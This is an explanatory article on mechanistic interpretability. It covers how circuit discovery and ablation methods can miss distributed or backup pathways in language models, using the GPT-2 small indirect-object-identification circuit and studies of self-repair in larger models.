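# When one behaviour has several circuits: distributed implementations in language models and why circuit discovery can miss them

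## What a circuit is and how its parts are scored

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to work out, part by part, how a trained neural network computes its output. The field's best-known product is the circuit, a small subset of the network's parts and the connections between them that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Circuit discovery is the search for that subset. Most of this work so far has dealt with language models, which are networks that predict the next piece of a text. A surprisingly large share has dealt with just one, GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019.

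Circuit discovery normally ends with one circuit per behaviour. A growing number of experiments suggest that some behaviours have several, and that the usual methods can miss all but the most prominent. Researchers disagree about how to interpret these experiments, and much of the disagreement is about what the basic scores measure.

### The network as a graph

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. A stack of layers then processes these lists. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads move information between token positions, and the MLP, a block of neurons, processes each position separately.

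These parts combine by addition, and that is why one can draw the network as a graph. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the running state at each position, which they call the residual stream, as the plain sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have put out. A head or MLP takes the stream as input, computes something and adds the result back. For one layer:

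state after the layer = state before it + outputs of its heads + output of its MLP

Twelve layers in a row then give:

final state = embedding + outputs of all 144 heads + outputs of all 12 MLPs

(Both lines leave out biases and a rescaling step called layer normalisation, as Elhage and colleagues do.) The model uses the final state to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

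Components add to the stream and never overwrite it, so a later component can cancel an earlier output only by adding its negative. The input to a head in layer 9 therefore still includes the output of a head in layer 2, and the two are directly linked despite the six layers between them. Such a link is called an edge, and a component is a head, an MLP or anything else a researcher chooses to alter separately. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a head receives edges from every component in earlier layers, an MLP receives those and also edges from the heads in its own layer, and the output receives edges from everything. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, counting each head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs. The queries and keys determine which positions the head draws on, and the values are what it copies. A circuit is a subset of these components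 and edges.

Researchers partly choose how to divide the model into a graph, and the circuit they find depends on that choice. They can treat single neurons as components, for example, or count a head at each token position as a separate component.

### A sentence with two names

The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the rule for finding it is simple: of the two names, take the one that does not occur twice. The task goes by the name of indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured success by the logit difference:

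logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

A positive difference means that the model prefers the right name. Over 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The probability of the right name averaged only 49%, since many other words can follow "gave a drink to", which is one reason to use the difference instead. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also recommends the difference because a component that raises the logits of both names equally does not change it. Such a component may well matter for producing a name at all, but it does not help the model choose between Mary and John.

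The circuit Wang and colleagues found consists of 26 attention heads, some of which copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

### Removing parts and swapping them

To learn whether a component matters for IOI, a researcher changes its output and measures the effect on the logit difference. Replacing the output with something uninformative is called ablation, and three replacements are common.

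Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It is easy to do, but later components may depend on the average level of the output they usually receive, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it. They switched to mean ablation, which replaces the output with the component's average over a set of reference prompts. Their reference prompts had the same templates but three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. The average keeps what those prompts have in common, such as the presence of a name at a given position, but loses what varies between them, such as which name it is. However, the average can be a value that the component never produces. In their survey, Rai and colleagues give the example of a component whose outputs all lie on a circle, so that their mean is the centre, where no output lies. Resample ablation avoids this problem by using the component's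 output from one other prompt.

Activation patching is the general form of that last operation. An activation is a component's output on a given prompt. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, say the one about Mary and John, and on a corrupted prompt in which the names no longer point to Mary, storing all the activations from both runs. In a third run, the researcher uses one of these prompts again but replaces one activation with the stored one from the other prompt, and the model recomputes everything downstream. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two versions of this test. Noising puts the corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary, while denoising puts the clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient. Researchers can also patch an edge by changing the activation only in the input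 to one later component and leaving the original in the inputs to all the others.

### From scores to a circuit

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) reviewed several circuits that researchers had found by hand and identified a common procedure. The researchers chose a behaviour, a set of prompts that shows it and a metric. They then decided what would count as a component, ran many patching experiments and removed whatever proved unnecessary.

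Conmy and colleagues automated the pruning with an algorithm called ACDC, which starts at the output and works backwards through the components. For each incoming edge, it replaces the edge's value with the value from a corrupted prompt and measures how much further the output probabilities drift from those of the intact model (using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions). If the extra drift is below a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

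Testing edges one at a time is slow, so many later methods use gradients to estimate each edge's effect, called its attribution score, without a separate experiment for each one. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes how these scores usually become a circuit. The researcher averages each edge's score over all the prompts, ranks the edges, and keeps the fewest top-ranked edges that together reproduce enough of the model's performance, generally 80% or more, on prompts held back for testing.

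Three checks on the result come from the IOI study. F(M) is the average logit difference of the intact model M, and F(C) is the average with everything outside the circuit C ablated.

Faithfulness asks whether the gap |F(M) − F(C)| is small. For the 26 heads it was 0.46, so the circuit alone reached 87% of the model's 3.56. Later work often uses a rescaled version:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

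F(∅) is the score with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it scores no better than the model with every component ablated. Values above 1 occur when the circuit alone scores higher than the full model.

Wang and colleagues saw that faithfulness was too weak a test, and explained why with an imaginary model. It contains two identical, separate circuits, C1 and C2, and gives the right answer if either one does. A researcher who has found only C1 has a perfectly faithful circuit and half the story. But remove C1 from both sides of the comparison: the researcher's circuit is now empty and fails, while the model carries on with C2. Completeness turns this into a requirement. For every subset K of the circuit, the gap

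|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. Nobody can check every subset, since 26 heads already have some 67 million. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the gaps stayed small. Then they let a greedy search look for the worst case, adding one component at a time, and it found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the whole of the model's original score. By its own strictest test, then, the most studied circuit in the field is incomplete, and its discoverers reported as much.

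Minimality guards against padding. For every component v in the circuit there should be some set K whose removal makes v matter, so that

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. The detour through K looks fussy, but the imaginary model shows the need for it. If a circuit includes both C1 and C2, taking one component out of C1 changes nothing, because C2 still delivers the answer. With C2 gone, the same removal is fatal. All the heads in the IOI circuit passed, some of them narrowly, with an effect of about 1% of the original logit difference.

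### One mechanism by assumption

Researchers choose narrow tasks for circuit work because they hope to isolate one algorithm, as Conmy and colleagues say. This is a sensible way to begin, but the routine has no step to check whether they have isolated only one.

An edge that scores 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half has the same average score, 0.5, as an edge that scores 0.5 on every prompt, so averaging makes the two indistinguishable. Rai and colleagues (2026) argue that averaging treats every prompt as an instance of the same computation. They also tested the worst case by pooling prompts from two quite different tasks, and the standard procedure returned one circuit that did well on both.

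Each score also estimates the effect of changing one component or edge while the others stay as they are. Scoring every pair of edges in GPT-2 small would take about half a billion measurements, so people settle for scoring single edges. ACDC is a partial exception, because each edge it deletes stays deleted while it tests the next one. This makes the result depend on the order of testing, and Conmy and colleagues noticed one case where the order changed what they found.

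Finally, the procedure returns one graph. Behind this is a belief that Chen and colleagues call the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, which holds that each function of the model sits in one unique, or nearly unique, mechanism. They point out that the field's benchmarks reward methods that fit this belief. Some grade a method by how well it recovers a known circuit, others by how small a circuit it can find without losing performance. A method that found a genuine second circuit would score worse on both kinds, because the first would count the extra parts as false positives and the second would penalise the added size. This is fair when the benchmark's designers built the network themselves around a known algorithm, but much less fair when somebody found the "known" circuit in GPT-2 small by the same routine, as in part of the test that Conmy and colleagues set for ACDC.

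### What "several circuits" can mean

A secondary circuit is a set of components, other than the circuit found first, that produces part of a behaviour or can produce it. The term covers at least four different arrangements.

Duplicate pathways are both active, and either is enough to produce the behaviour. A backup pathway contributes little until another pathway is removed. Additive pathways each supply part of the result. Input-dependent pathways handle different prompts of the same task.

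Duplicates and backups both preserve a behaviour when part of the model is removed, but in the intact model duplicates are active and backups are mostly inactive. Chen and colleagues rely on this distinction when they argue that the circuits they found coexist in normal operation and that backups cannot explain them. A real network need not fit neatly into these categories. Two pathways might add their contributions together on most prompts and divide the work on others.

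Biologists have an older word for the general idea, degeneracy. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define it as the ability of structurally different elements to do the same job. The genetic code is a familiar example. Degeneracy differs from redundancy, which is duplication of the same part. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* compares a boat with sails and oars, which is degenerate, to a boat with two engines, which is only redundant.

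All four arrangements require distinct pathways, but finding two different lists of edges does not show that the pathways are distinct. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models in the open Pythia family, some using prompts with common words and others using prompts with rare words. The circuits had different edges, but the paper found no reliable evidence that they computed anything different. A search that has to keep some edges and drop others can return many different circuits for one mechanism.

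## The backup heads in GPT-2 small

The IOI circuit contains a backup pathway. Eight of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues put in the circuit contribute little to the answer until a researcher ablates three of the others. Later groups have repeated the measurements with other prompts and another kind of ablation, and the basic finding has held up, though "backup" is a slightly misleading name for these heads.

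### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output using a technique they call path patching. It replaces one head's output with the output that head produces on a prompt with three unrelated names, but only along the direct routes from that head to a chosen destination. The other heads keep their original values, so the change in the logit difference reflects what the head sends directly to that destination.

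An example prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A head attends to a word when it gives that word's position a large weight in the mixture it copies from.

Three duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and write the position of the first into the residual stream. Four induction heads supply the same information indirectly. Two previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went", and the induction heads then attend from the second "John" to "went".

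Four S-inhibition heads work at the last word, "to" (S stands for the subject, here John). They attend to the second "John" and copy what the earlier heads have stored there into the queries of the name movers, which lowers the name movers' attention to "John". Two signals pass through them: where the repeated name first stood, and which name it is. By patching in outputs from altered prompts, Wang and colleagues could reverse each signal separately, and a simple sum came close to their results:

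logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal counts as 1 when it is correct and −1 when it is reversed. With both reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model's output favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

Three name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer then head, both counted from zero), write the answer. They also work at the last word, where on average they put 59% of their attention on the right name and copy it to the output. The copying is visible in their weights. If a name mover attended only to one name, that name would be among its five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to the right name but lower its logit.

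That makes 18 heads, and the other eight are the backups.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the circuit again on 200 prompts of the same kind. The model scored 3.48 and the circuit alone scored 3.12, or 90% of the model's score, close to the 87% in the original paper. They then inserted "Mary was happy" just before the second mention of John. Both names now occur twice, so the rule of discarding the repeated name gives no answer. The model scored 2.12, while the circuit alone scored higher, at 2.72. With a third "Mary", the model scored 1.23 and the circuit 3.17.

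The ablation explains this result. Running the circuit alone means ablating every route outside it, including those that would have carried the extra "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads. Only the repeated "John" reached them, so the S-inhibition heads had just one name to suppress. The circuit was therefore right for a reason that does not hold in the intact model. Ablating one part of a network can change what the rest computes, and Wang and colleagues had already found a clearer case of this with the name movers.

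### Ablating the name movers

Most classes in the circuit contain several heads with similar functions, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. When they ablated the three name movers they had already found, all at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, far less than one would expect from removing the heads with the largest positive direct effect on the answer.

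The researchers then repeated the path patching with the name movers still ablated. Heads whose direct effect had been slightly positive were now the main contributors, and the negative head 10.7 now raised the logit difference instead of lowering it. Some S-inhibition heads also contributed, but these already had a class. From the rest, the researchers kept the eight heads with an effect above 2% and named them backup name movers. They describe this selection as arbitrary and say that the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

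In the intact model, the eight backup heads behave in several different ways. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resemble the name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 mostly copies the wrong name, and 9.7 attends to the second "John".

Nevertheless, most of the backup heads matter once the name movers are gone. Wang and colleagues removed six of them one after another from the isolated circuit, which is more fragile than the full model. The circuit scored 2.11 without the name movers and 0.81 once the six backups were also removed. The largest single drop, 0.42, came from removing 11.2, even though that head favours "John" in the intact model.

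The paper suggests that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, produced the compensation, but leaves the question open.

### What the completeness test caught

Wang and colleagues also assembled a smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backups, the negative name movers and a few minor heads. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46. On faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit is better.

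Part of the reason is probably that the smaller circuit also leaves out the two negative heads. Removing them from the larger circuit raised its score to 4.07, well above the intact model's 3.56. The smaller circuit lacks both heads that raise the score and heads that lower it, so the two omissions can offset each other.

The completeness test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the model, then compares how well each still performs the task. If the three name movers are removed, the 13-head circuit has no heads left to copy a name to the output, while the model still has its backups and hardly changes, so the gap between circuit and model is large. The 26-head circuit includes the backups, so it keeps much more of the behaviour. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads was enough to show that the 13-head circuit was incomplete, and the 26-head circuit did well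 on both tests.

This success is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had picked the backups by ablating the name movers, so the circuit was built to pass a test that ablates them again. The greedy search was a more independent check because it combined heads from different classes. One set it found consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The two circuits did about equally badly on sets like these.

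Since the test removes the same heads from the full model and the circuit, such a gap can only come from something the circuit leaves out, either heads outside the 26 or the 26 acting at other positions in the sentence. Adding the backup heads fixed the one failure that had led to their discovery. The circuit still lacks whatever else compensates when several stages are damaged together, which Wang and colleagues left for future work.

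### The hand-off measured again

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the eight backup heads to test a method that scores every head again with the name movers ablated. They needed a documented list of backup heads to check the results against, and they say GPT-2 small is the only model that has one.

They also measured how the heads' direct contributions shift. A head's direct contribution is the part of its output that points towards "Mary" and away from "John" when the model converts its final state into logits. The figures are averages over four sets of 96 prompts.

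| | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(The contributions do not add up exactly to the logit difference, because the MLPs and the embedding also feed into it.)

Gong and colleagues found that the logit difference falls by 11%, about twice the 5% in Wang and colleagues' 2022 paper, and that it starts at 2.57 instead of 3.56. The lower starting point can only come from the prompts, because nothing has been ablated yet. Gong and colleagues used a single template in which the correct name always comes first, while Wang and colleagues used 15 templates and both name orders. Nainani and colleagues measured 3.48 with several templates, which fits this explanation.

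The size of the drop may also depend on the type of ablation. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, and Wang and colleagues used mean ablation. Most of the behaviour survives in both experiments, but neither separates the effect of the prompts from that of the ablation, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the difference between 5% and 11%.

The table also shows that the backups provide only part of the compensation. Ablating the name movers removes 2.52, of which the backups make up for 1.11 and the other heads for 1.17. The negative name movers probably account for much of the 1.17. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributed 39% of the compensation on this task to the two negative name movers. These heads suppress a name that earlier heads are already copying, so they have less to suppress when the name movers are ablated. The backups instead attend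 less to a name when the name movers copy it.

The eight backup heads, as a group, were already active in the intact model. Their combined direct contribution was +0.57, nearly a quarter of the name movers'. This is easy to miss in a ranking of single heads because the backups contribute only 0.07 each on average, compared with 0.84 for the name movers.

Gong and colleagues also compared separate and joint ablations. These are the resulting drops in the logit difference:

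| Ablated heads | Sum of single-head ablations | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating the backups alone does about as much damage as ablating the name movers alone. Based on these two experiments alone, either group could be the backup for the other, but their direct contributions distinguish them. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times the total damage from the eleven single ablations. The interaction effect, which is the damage from the joint ablation minus that total, is 0.63. A random set of eleven heads showed almost no interaction effect.

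Even with all eleven heads removed, about half of the logit difference remains, and the model still prefers the right name on 71% of the prompts. Some of the ability to choose between the names must therefore lie outside both groups. The list of eight backups is also incomplete. Without ablating the name movers, Gong and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy names but contribute little in the intact model. They found three known backups and two new heads, 11.1 and 11.6. When they then ablated the name movers, the direct contribution of these five heads rose more than that of comparable heads.

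The backups seem to respond gradually as the name movers' output shrinks, with no sign of a switch that turns them on. Gong and colleagues scaled that output down in steps of a quarter and, at each step, measured the average fall in the logit difference when they also ablated one backup. The fall grew almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. Over the same range, the backups' direct contribution roughly tripled while the size of their output grew by only 15%, so most of the change seems to be in the direction of their output rather than its size.

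To test whether this response affects the answer, the researchers ablated the name movers and held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by 0.57 more than ablating the name movers alone, so the response accounts for part of the surviving behaviour. The eight heads are partly an additive pathway, because they contribute to the result even in the intact model, and partly a backup, because their share grows when the name movers are ablated.

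### A second circuit or a spare last step

The ablation results resemble those in Wang and colleagues' imaginary model with two circuits, C1 and C2. Removing either group of heads reduces performance only a little, but removing both reduces it a lot. However, the circuits in the imaginary model are separate from input to output, whereas Gong and colleagues describe the name movers and the backups as parallel paths that write the answer at the end of the same earlier computation.

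If the backup heads rely on the same earlier heads as the heads they replace, damage to those earlier heads should be much harder to make up for, and the results fit this. In the same experiments, ablating the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference by 1.31, and ablating the induction heads lowered it by 1.34. Either ablation does about as much harm as removing all eleven heads that write the name. Wang and colleagues' 2022 signal-reversal experiment also supports this. When they reversed what the S-inhibition heads send, the whole model, including the backup heads, switched to the wrong name. Backup heads with their own way of finding the repeated name should have kept favouring the right one.

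This evidence is indirect. Gong and colleagues took the shared routes from the 2022 circuit and did not measure each edge. In the reversal experiment, the name movers were intact and may have hidden the backups' effect. A cleaner test would ablate the name movers first and then reverse the S-inhibition signals. If the backups use the same signals, the answer should flip again.

On present evidence, the backup heads are better described as extra members of the first circuit that provide a spare version of its last step. They still count as a secondary circuit in the loose sense, but they cannot identify the repeated name themselves, so they are unlikely to restore the correct answer if a researcher damages the earlier stages.

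In those earlier stages, the duplicate-token heads and the induction heads both encode where the repeated name first appeared. They compute this in different ways, which makes them a better example of degeneracy than the backup heads. Yet neither group can replace the other, even though they provide the same information. In the isolated circuit, removing the duplicate-token heads left a logit difference of 0.60, and removing the induction heads left 0.97.

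## Self-repair in larger models: recruited backups or standing opposition

Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that the compensation seen in GPT-2 small on one task also occurs in larger models, on factual questions and on ordinary text. Researchers call this self-repair, the partial recovery of a behaviour when other components change their contributions after an ablation. The studies and their models are now old, but researchers still dispute how to interpret the measurements. A component that contributes more after an ablation may be a backup that the ablation activated, or it may have been opposing the ablated component all along and now has nothing to oppose.

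### Whole layers in Chinchilla

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally, and measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest.

They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit, with all other outputs held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when they ablate the layer and let everything downstream recompute. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

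To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time, using activations from 15 other prompts, and measured the direct effect of every later layer again. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more and the other attention layers hardly changed. The late MLPs behaved differently. Many of them lower the logit of the leading token in the intact model, and after the ablation they lowered it less. Adding up all these changes gives the total compensation:

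compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

When middle layers were ablated, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relation was tightest at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit on the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts. But almost all of the compensation for ablating layer 23 came from MLPs that had stopped pushing the logit down. The attention layers that gain influence, which give the Hydra effect its name, mattered more after ablations in earlier layers. The 70% therefore combines the attention layers' increased influence, which looks like a backup, with the MLPs' reduced opposition, which does not.

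The model was also trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause of self-repair. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as the cause in GPT-2 small.

A toy model in the same paper shows why it is hard to separate the two processes by ablation alone. One component outputs x, a later one outputs f, and the result is y = x + f. In the intact model, x equals an input u.

- Erasure: f = −x. The later component cancels whatever arrives, so y is always 0.
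- Self-repair: f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise. The later component outputs nothing until x goes missing and then supplies the full value, so y is always u.

Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both cases, so a researcher who looks only at the change in y can't distinguish a component that erases x's effect from one that replaces it when x is removed.

### Single heads on ordinary text

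Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads and from factual prompts to general text. Their main example was Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on a million tokens of its own training data. They computed self-repair from two changes:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

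Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Replacing its output with its output on unrelated text reduces that contribution to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up for 60% of the loss.

A given head matters for few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged over the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes. The repair was imperfect, since ablating a head usually still lowered the correct token's logit. The amount of repair for the same head varied widely between tokens, and on some tokens the compensation exceeded the loss, so that ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. In Pythia-410M, head 20.14 had a sizeable direct effect, but that effect showed no clear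 relation to the change in logit when the head was ablated. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism and follows no simple rule.

### Where the compensation comes from

The best-understood mechanism is copy suppression, which McDougall and colleagues worked out for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. In the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a copy of "love". Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the output over ordinary web text.

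Negative heads cause self-repair only as a by-product. The two negative heads do not supply a copy of the answer, so their 39% share of the compensation on the IOI task comes from subtracting less.

The backup heads fit this account less well. McDougall and colleagues removed only the direction in the name movers' output that raises the logit of the correct name. This made little difference to most backups, so they must respond to something else that the name movers write.

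Some self-repair needs no responding component at all. Before the model computes its logits, LayerNorm divides the final state by a factor S that is proportional to the state's overall size. Ablating a head that points the same way as the rest of the state shrinks the state, and with it the divisor, so everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda write the result as

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

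where S′ is the factor after the ablation. Take an old logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 that drops to zero, and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the damage. On average, Rushing and Nanda attribute to rescaling an amount equal to about 30% of the ablated head's direct effect, a figure they consider rough because they had to cap extreme values. The type of ablation matters too. For one head in Pythia-160M the divisor shrank on 91% of tokens with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation. A researcher can exclude this source by freezing the factor at its intact value.

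Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the MLPs' contribution to single neurons. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding −0.7x, the net effect is 0.3x. Ablating the early component removes both terms, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the formula gives 0.7x of self-repair. They call this anti-erasure. On more than 40% of the tokens they examined in Llama-7B, the most strongly compensating neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But the neurons responsible vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most strongly on more than 16% of tokens.

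Copy suppression and anti-erasure both describe opposition that exists before any ablation, and more recent work suggests that such opposition is widespread. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in intact models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, a layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's output. The cosine similarity averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. When the researchers scaled the earlier layer's contribution, the correction changed roughly in proportion.

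This pattern cannot explain the backup heads in GPT-2, which was one of the two model families without it. We also can't tell from a negative similarity between whole layers whether the content they cancel matters for any particular answer.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute Rushing and Nanda's conclusion. They argue that self-repair has a single explanation: deleting a component releases opposition that was already present. They say earlier studies could not have seen this because full deletion measures the response at only one point, which cannot show whether the response is abrupt or gradual.

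Ahmad and colleagues address this by varying the signal gradually. They asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the attribute it asserts. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, account for 53% to 57% of the verdict, measured as the average logit of the correct answer words minus the average logit of the incorrect ones.

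Let a be the core neuron's activation on the given statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Then m = (a + a′)/2 is the midpoint and Δ = a′ − a the contrast. Forcing the neuron to any value v amounts to a dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

For example, suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that m = 4 and Δ = −4. On the true statement, leaving the neuron at 6 gives λ = +1, the intact model. Setting it to 4 gives λ = 0, where it no longer distinguishes true from false. Setting it to 2 gives λ = −1, the full signal for the wrong verdict. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which gives λ = −2 and pushes the model towards "false" harder than a real false statement would.

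Every standard ablation falls somewhere on this axis, but its position depends on the data. Mean ablation is neutral on average, yet its dose reached magnitudes as large as 5.1 on pairs whose two activations nearly coincide. Resample ablation can fall near +1 or near −1, depending on whether the donor prompt is true or false. This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, though nobody has shown that it does. λ is undefined for a passage of ordinary text because the passage has no partner with the opposite answer.

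At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution E of many units downstream of the core: single neurons, output channels of attention heads, and directions taken from the weight matrices. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where they had given the core the same dose, and recorded how much of the correct verdict this erased. A positive E means that the unit supports the verdict, and a negative E that it opposes it. Between λ = −1 and λ = +1 they describe the result as a straight line:

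E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ is the unit's coupling to the core, and "own" is what it contributes when the core is neutral. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, since it contributes less to the verdict the more the core contributes. A unit with a positive γ is a relay. The fitted values for two neurons in the Mistral model give these contributions:

| Neuron | own | γ | E(+1), intact | E(0), core neutral | E(−1), core reversed |
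|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, no. 8773 (counterweight) | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 | +0.005 |
| Layer 24, no. 5072 (relay) | +0.070 | +0.042 | +0.112 | +0.070 | +0.028 |

When the core is neutralised, neuron 8773 still pushes against the right verdict, but only half as strongly as before. Its contribution therefore rises by 0.398, which would register as self-repair in an ablation study.

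Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The size of the slope correlated with how well the core's output direction matched the unit's input weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), which suggests that the coupling belongs to the trained model and is not a product of the intervention. The weights did not predict the slope's sign. Rescaling by the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes checked, so LayerNorm does not explain this result.

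### The IOI heads on the same axis

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and pairs of prompts that exchange the two names. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where the core can affect them. Seven of these followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, and backup head 11.2 had the next steepest, at −0.127.

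The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response, which straightened when the researchers also held head 10.7 fixed. This suggests that 11.10 had been responding to the core largely through 10.7.

As a test of the backup heads in particular, this is thinner than seven out of ten sounds. Of the eight backups that Wang and colleagues named, only four are among the seven. Two more, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response, and 9.0 and 9.7 share a layer with the core and cannot respond to it. (With another choice of reference values, all ten reachable heads passed, but the line predicted new doses less accurately.)

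The word "counterweight" can also mislead here, because a negative slope does not show that a head opposes the right answer. Head 10.0, one of the seven, is itself a name mover. It raises the right name in the intact model, and its negative slope means only that it does so less when the other two name movers are active. The eight backups, as a group, also favour the right name in the intact model.

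### How much of the backup evidence remains

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, every compensating component responds in proportion to a signal it already receives in the intact model. In that case, the evidence for backups can be sorted by what each component does once that signal is gone.

A pure suppressor's contribution can only return to zero. This reduces the measured damage, but if the model still gives the right answer, something else must be pushing towards it. The negative heads in GPT-2 small, the anti-erasure neurons and nearly all of the compensation at layer 23 in Chinchilla are of this kind, so they are not evidence of a second way to compute anything. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues feature, one per model, also have a negative "own". They support the right verdict only when the core's signal is reversed far enough that the core pushes towards the wrong verdict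 and the counterweights oppose it.

Other components do produce the answer. The eight backup heads push towards the right name about three times as strongly once the name movers are gone, and releasing a suppressor could not cause that increase. Ahmad and colleagues' fits contain a small example of the same kind, neuron 4907 in layer 24 of the Mistral model. With an "own" of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093, it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and +0.095 when the core is neutral, which is tiny next to a verdict margin of nearly 6. It counts as a counterweight because its slope is negative, but it behaves like a backup pathway. Of the 52 counterweights, 19 have a positive "own", and for all but three of those it is 0.015 or less.

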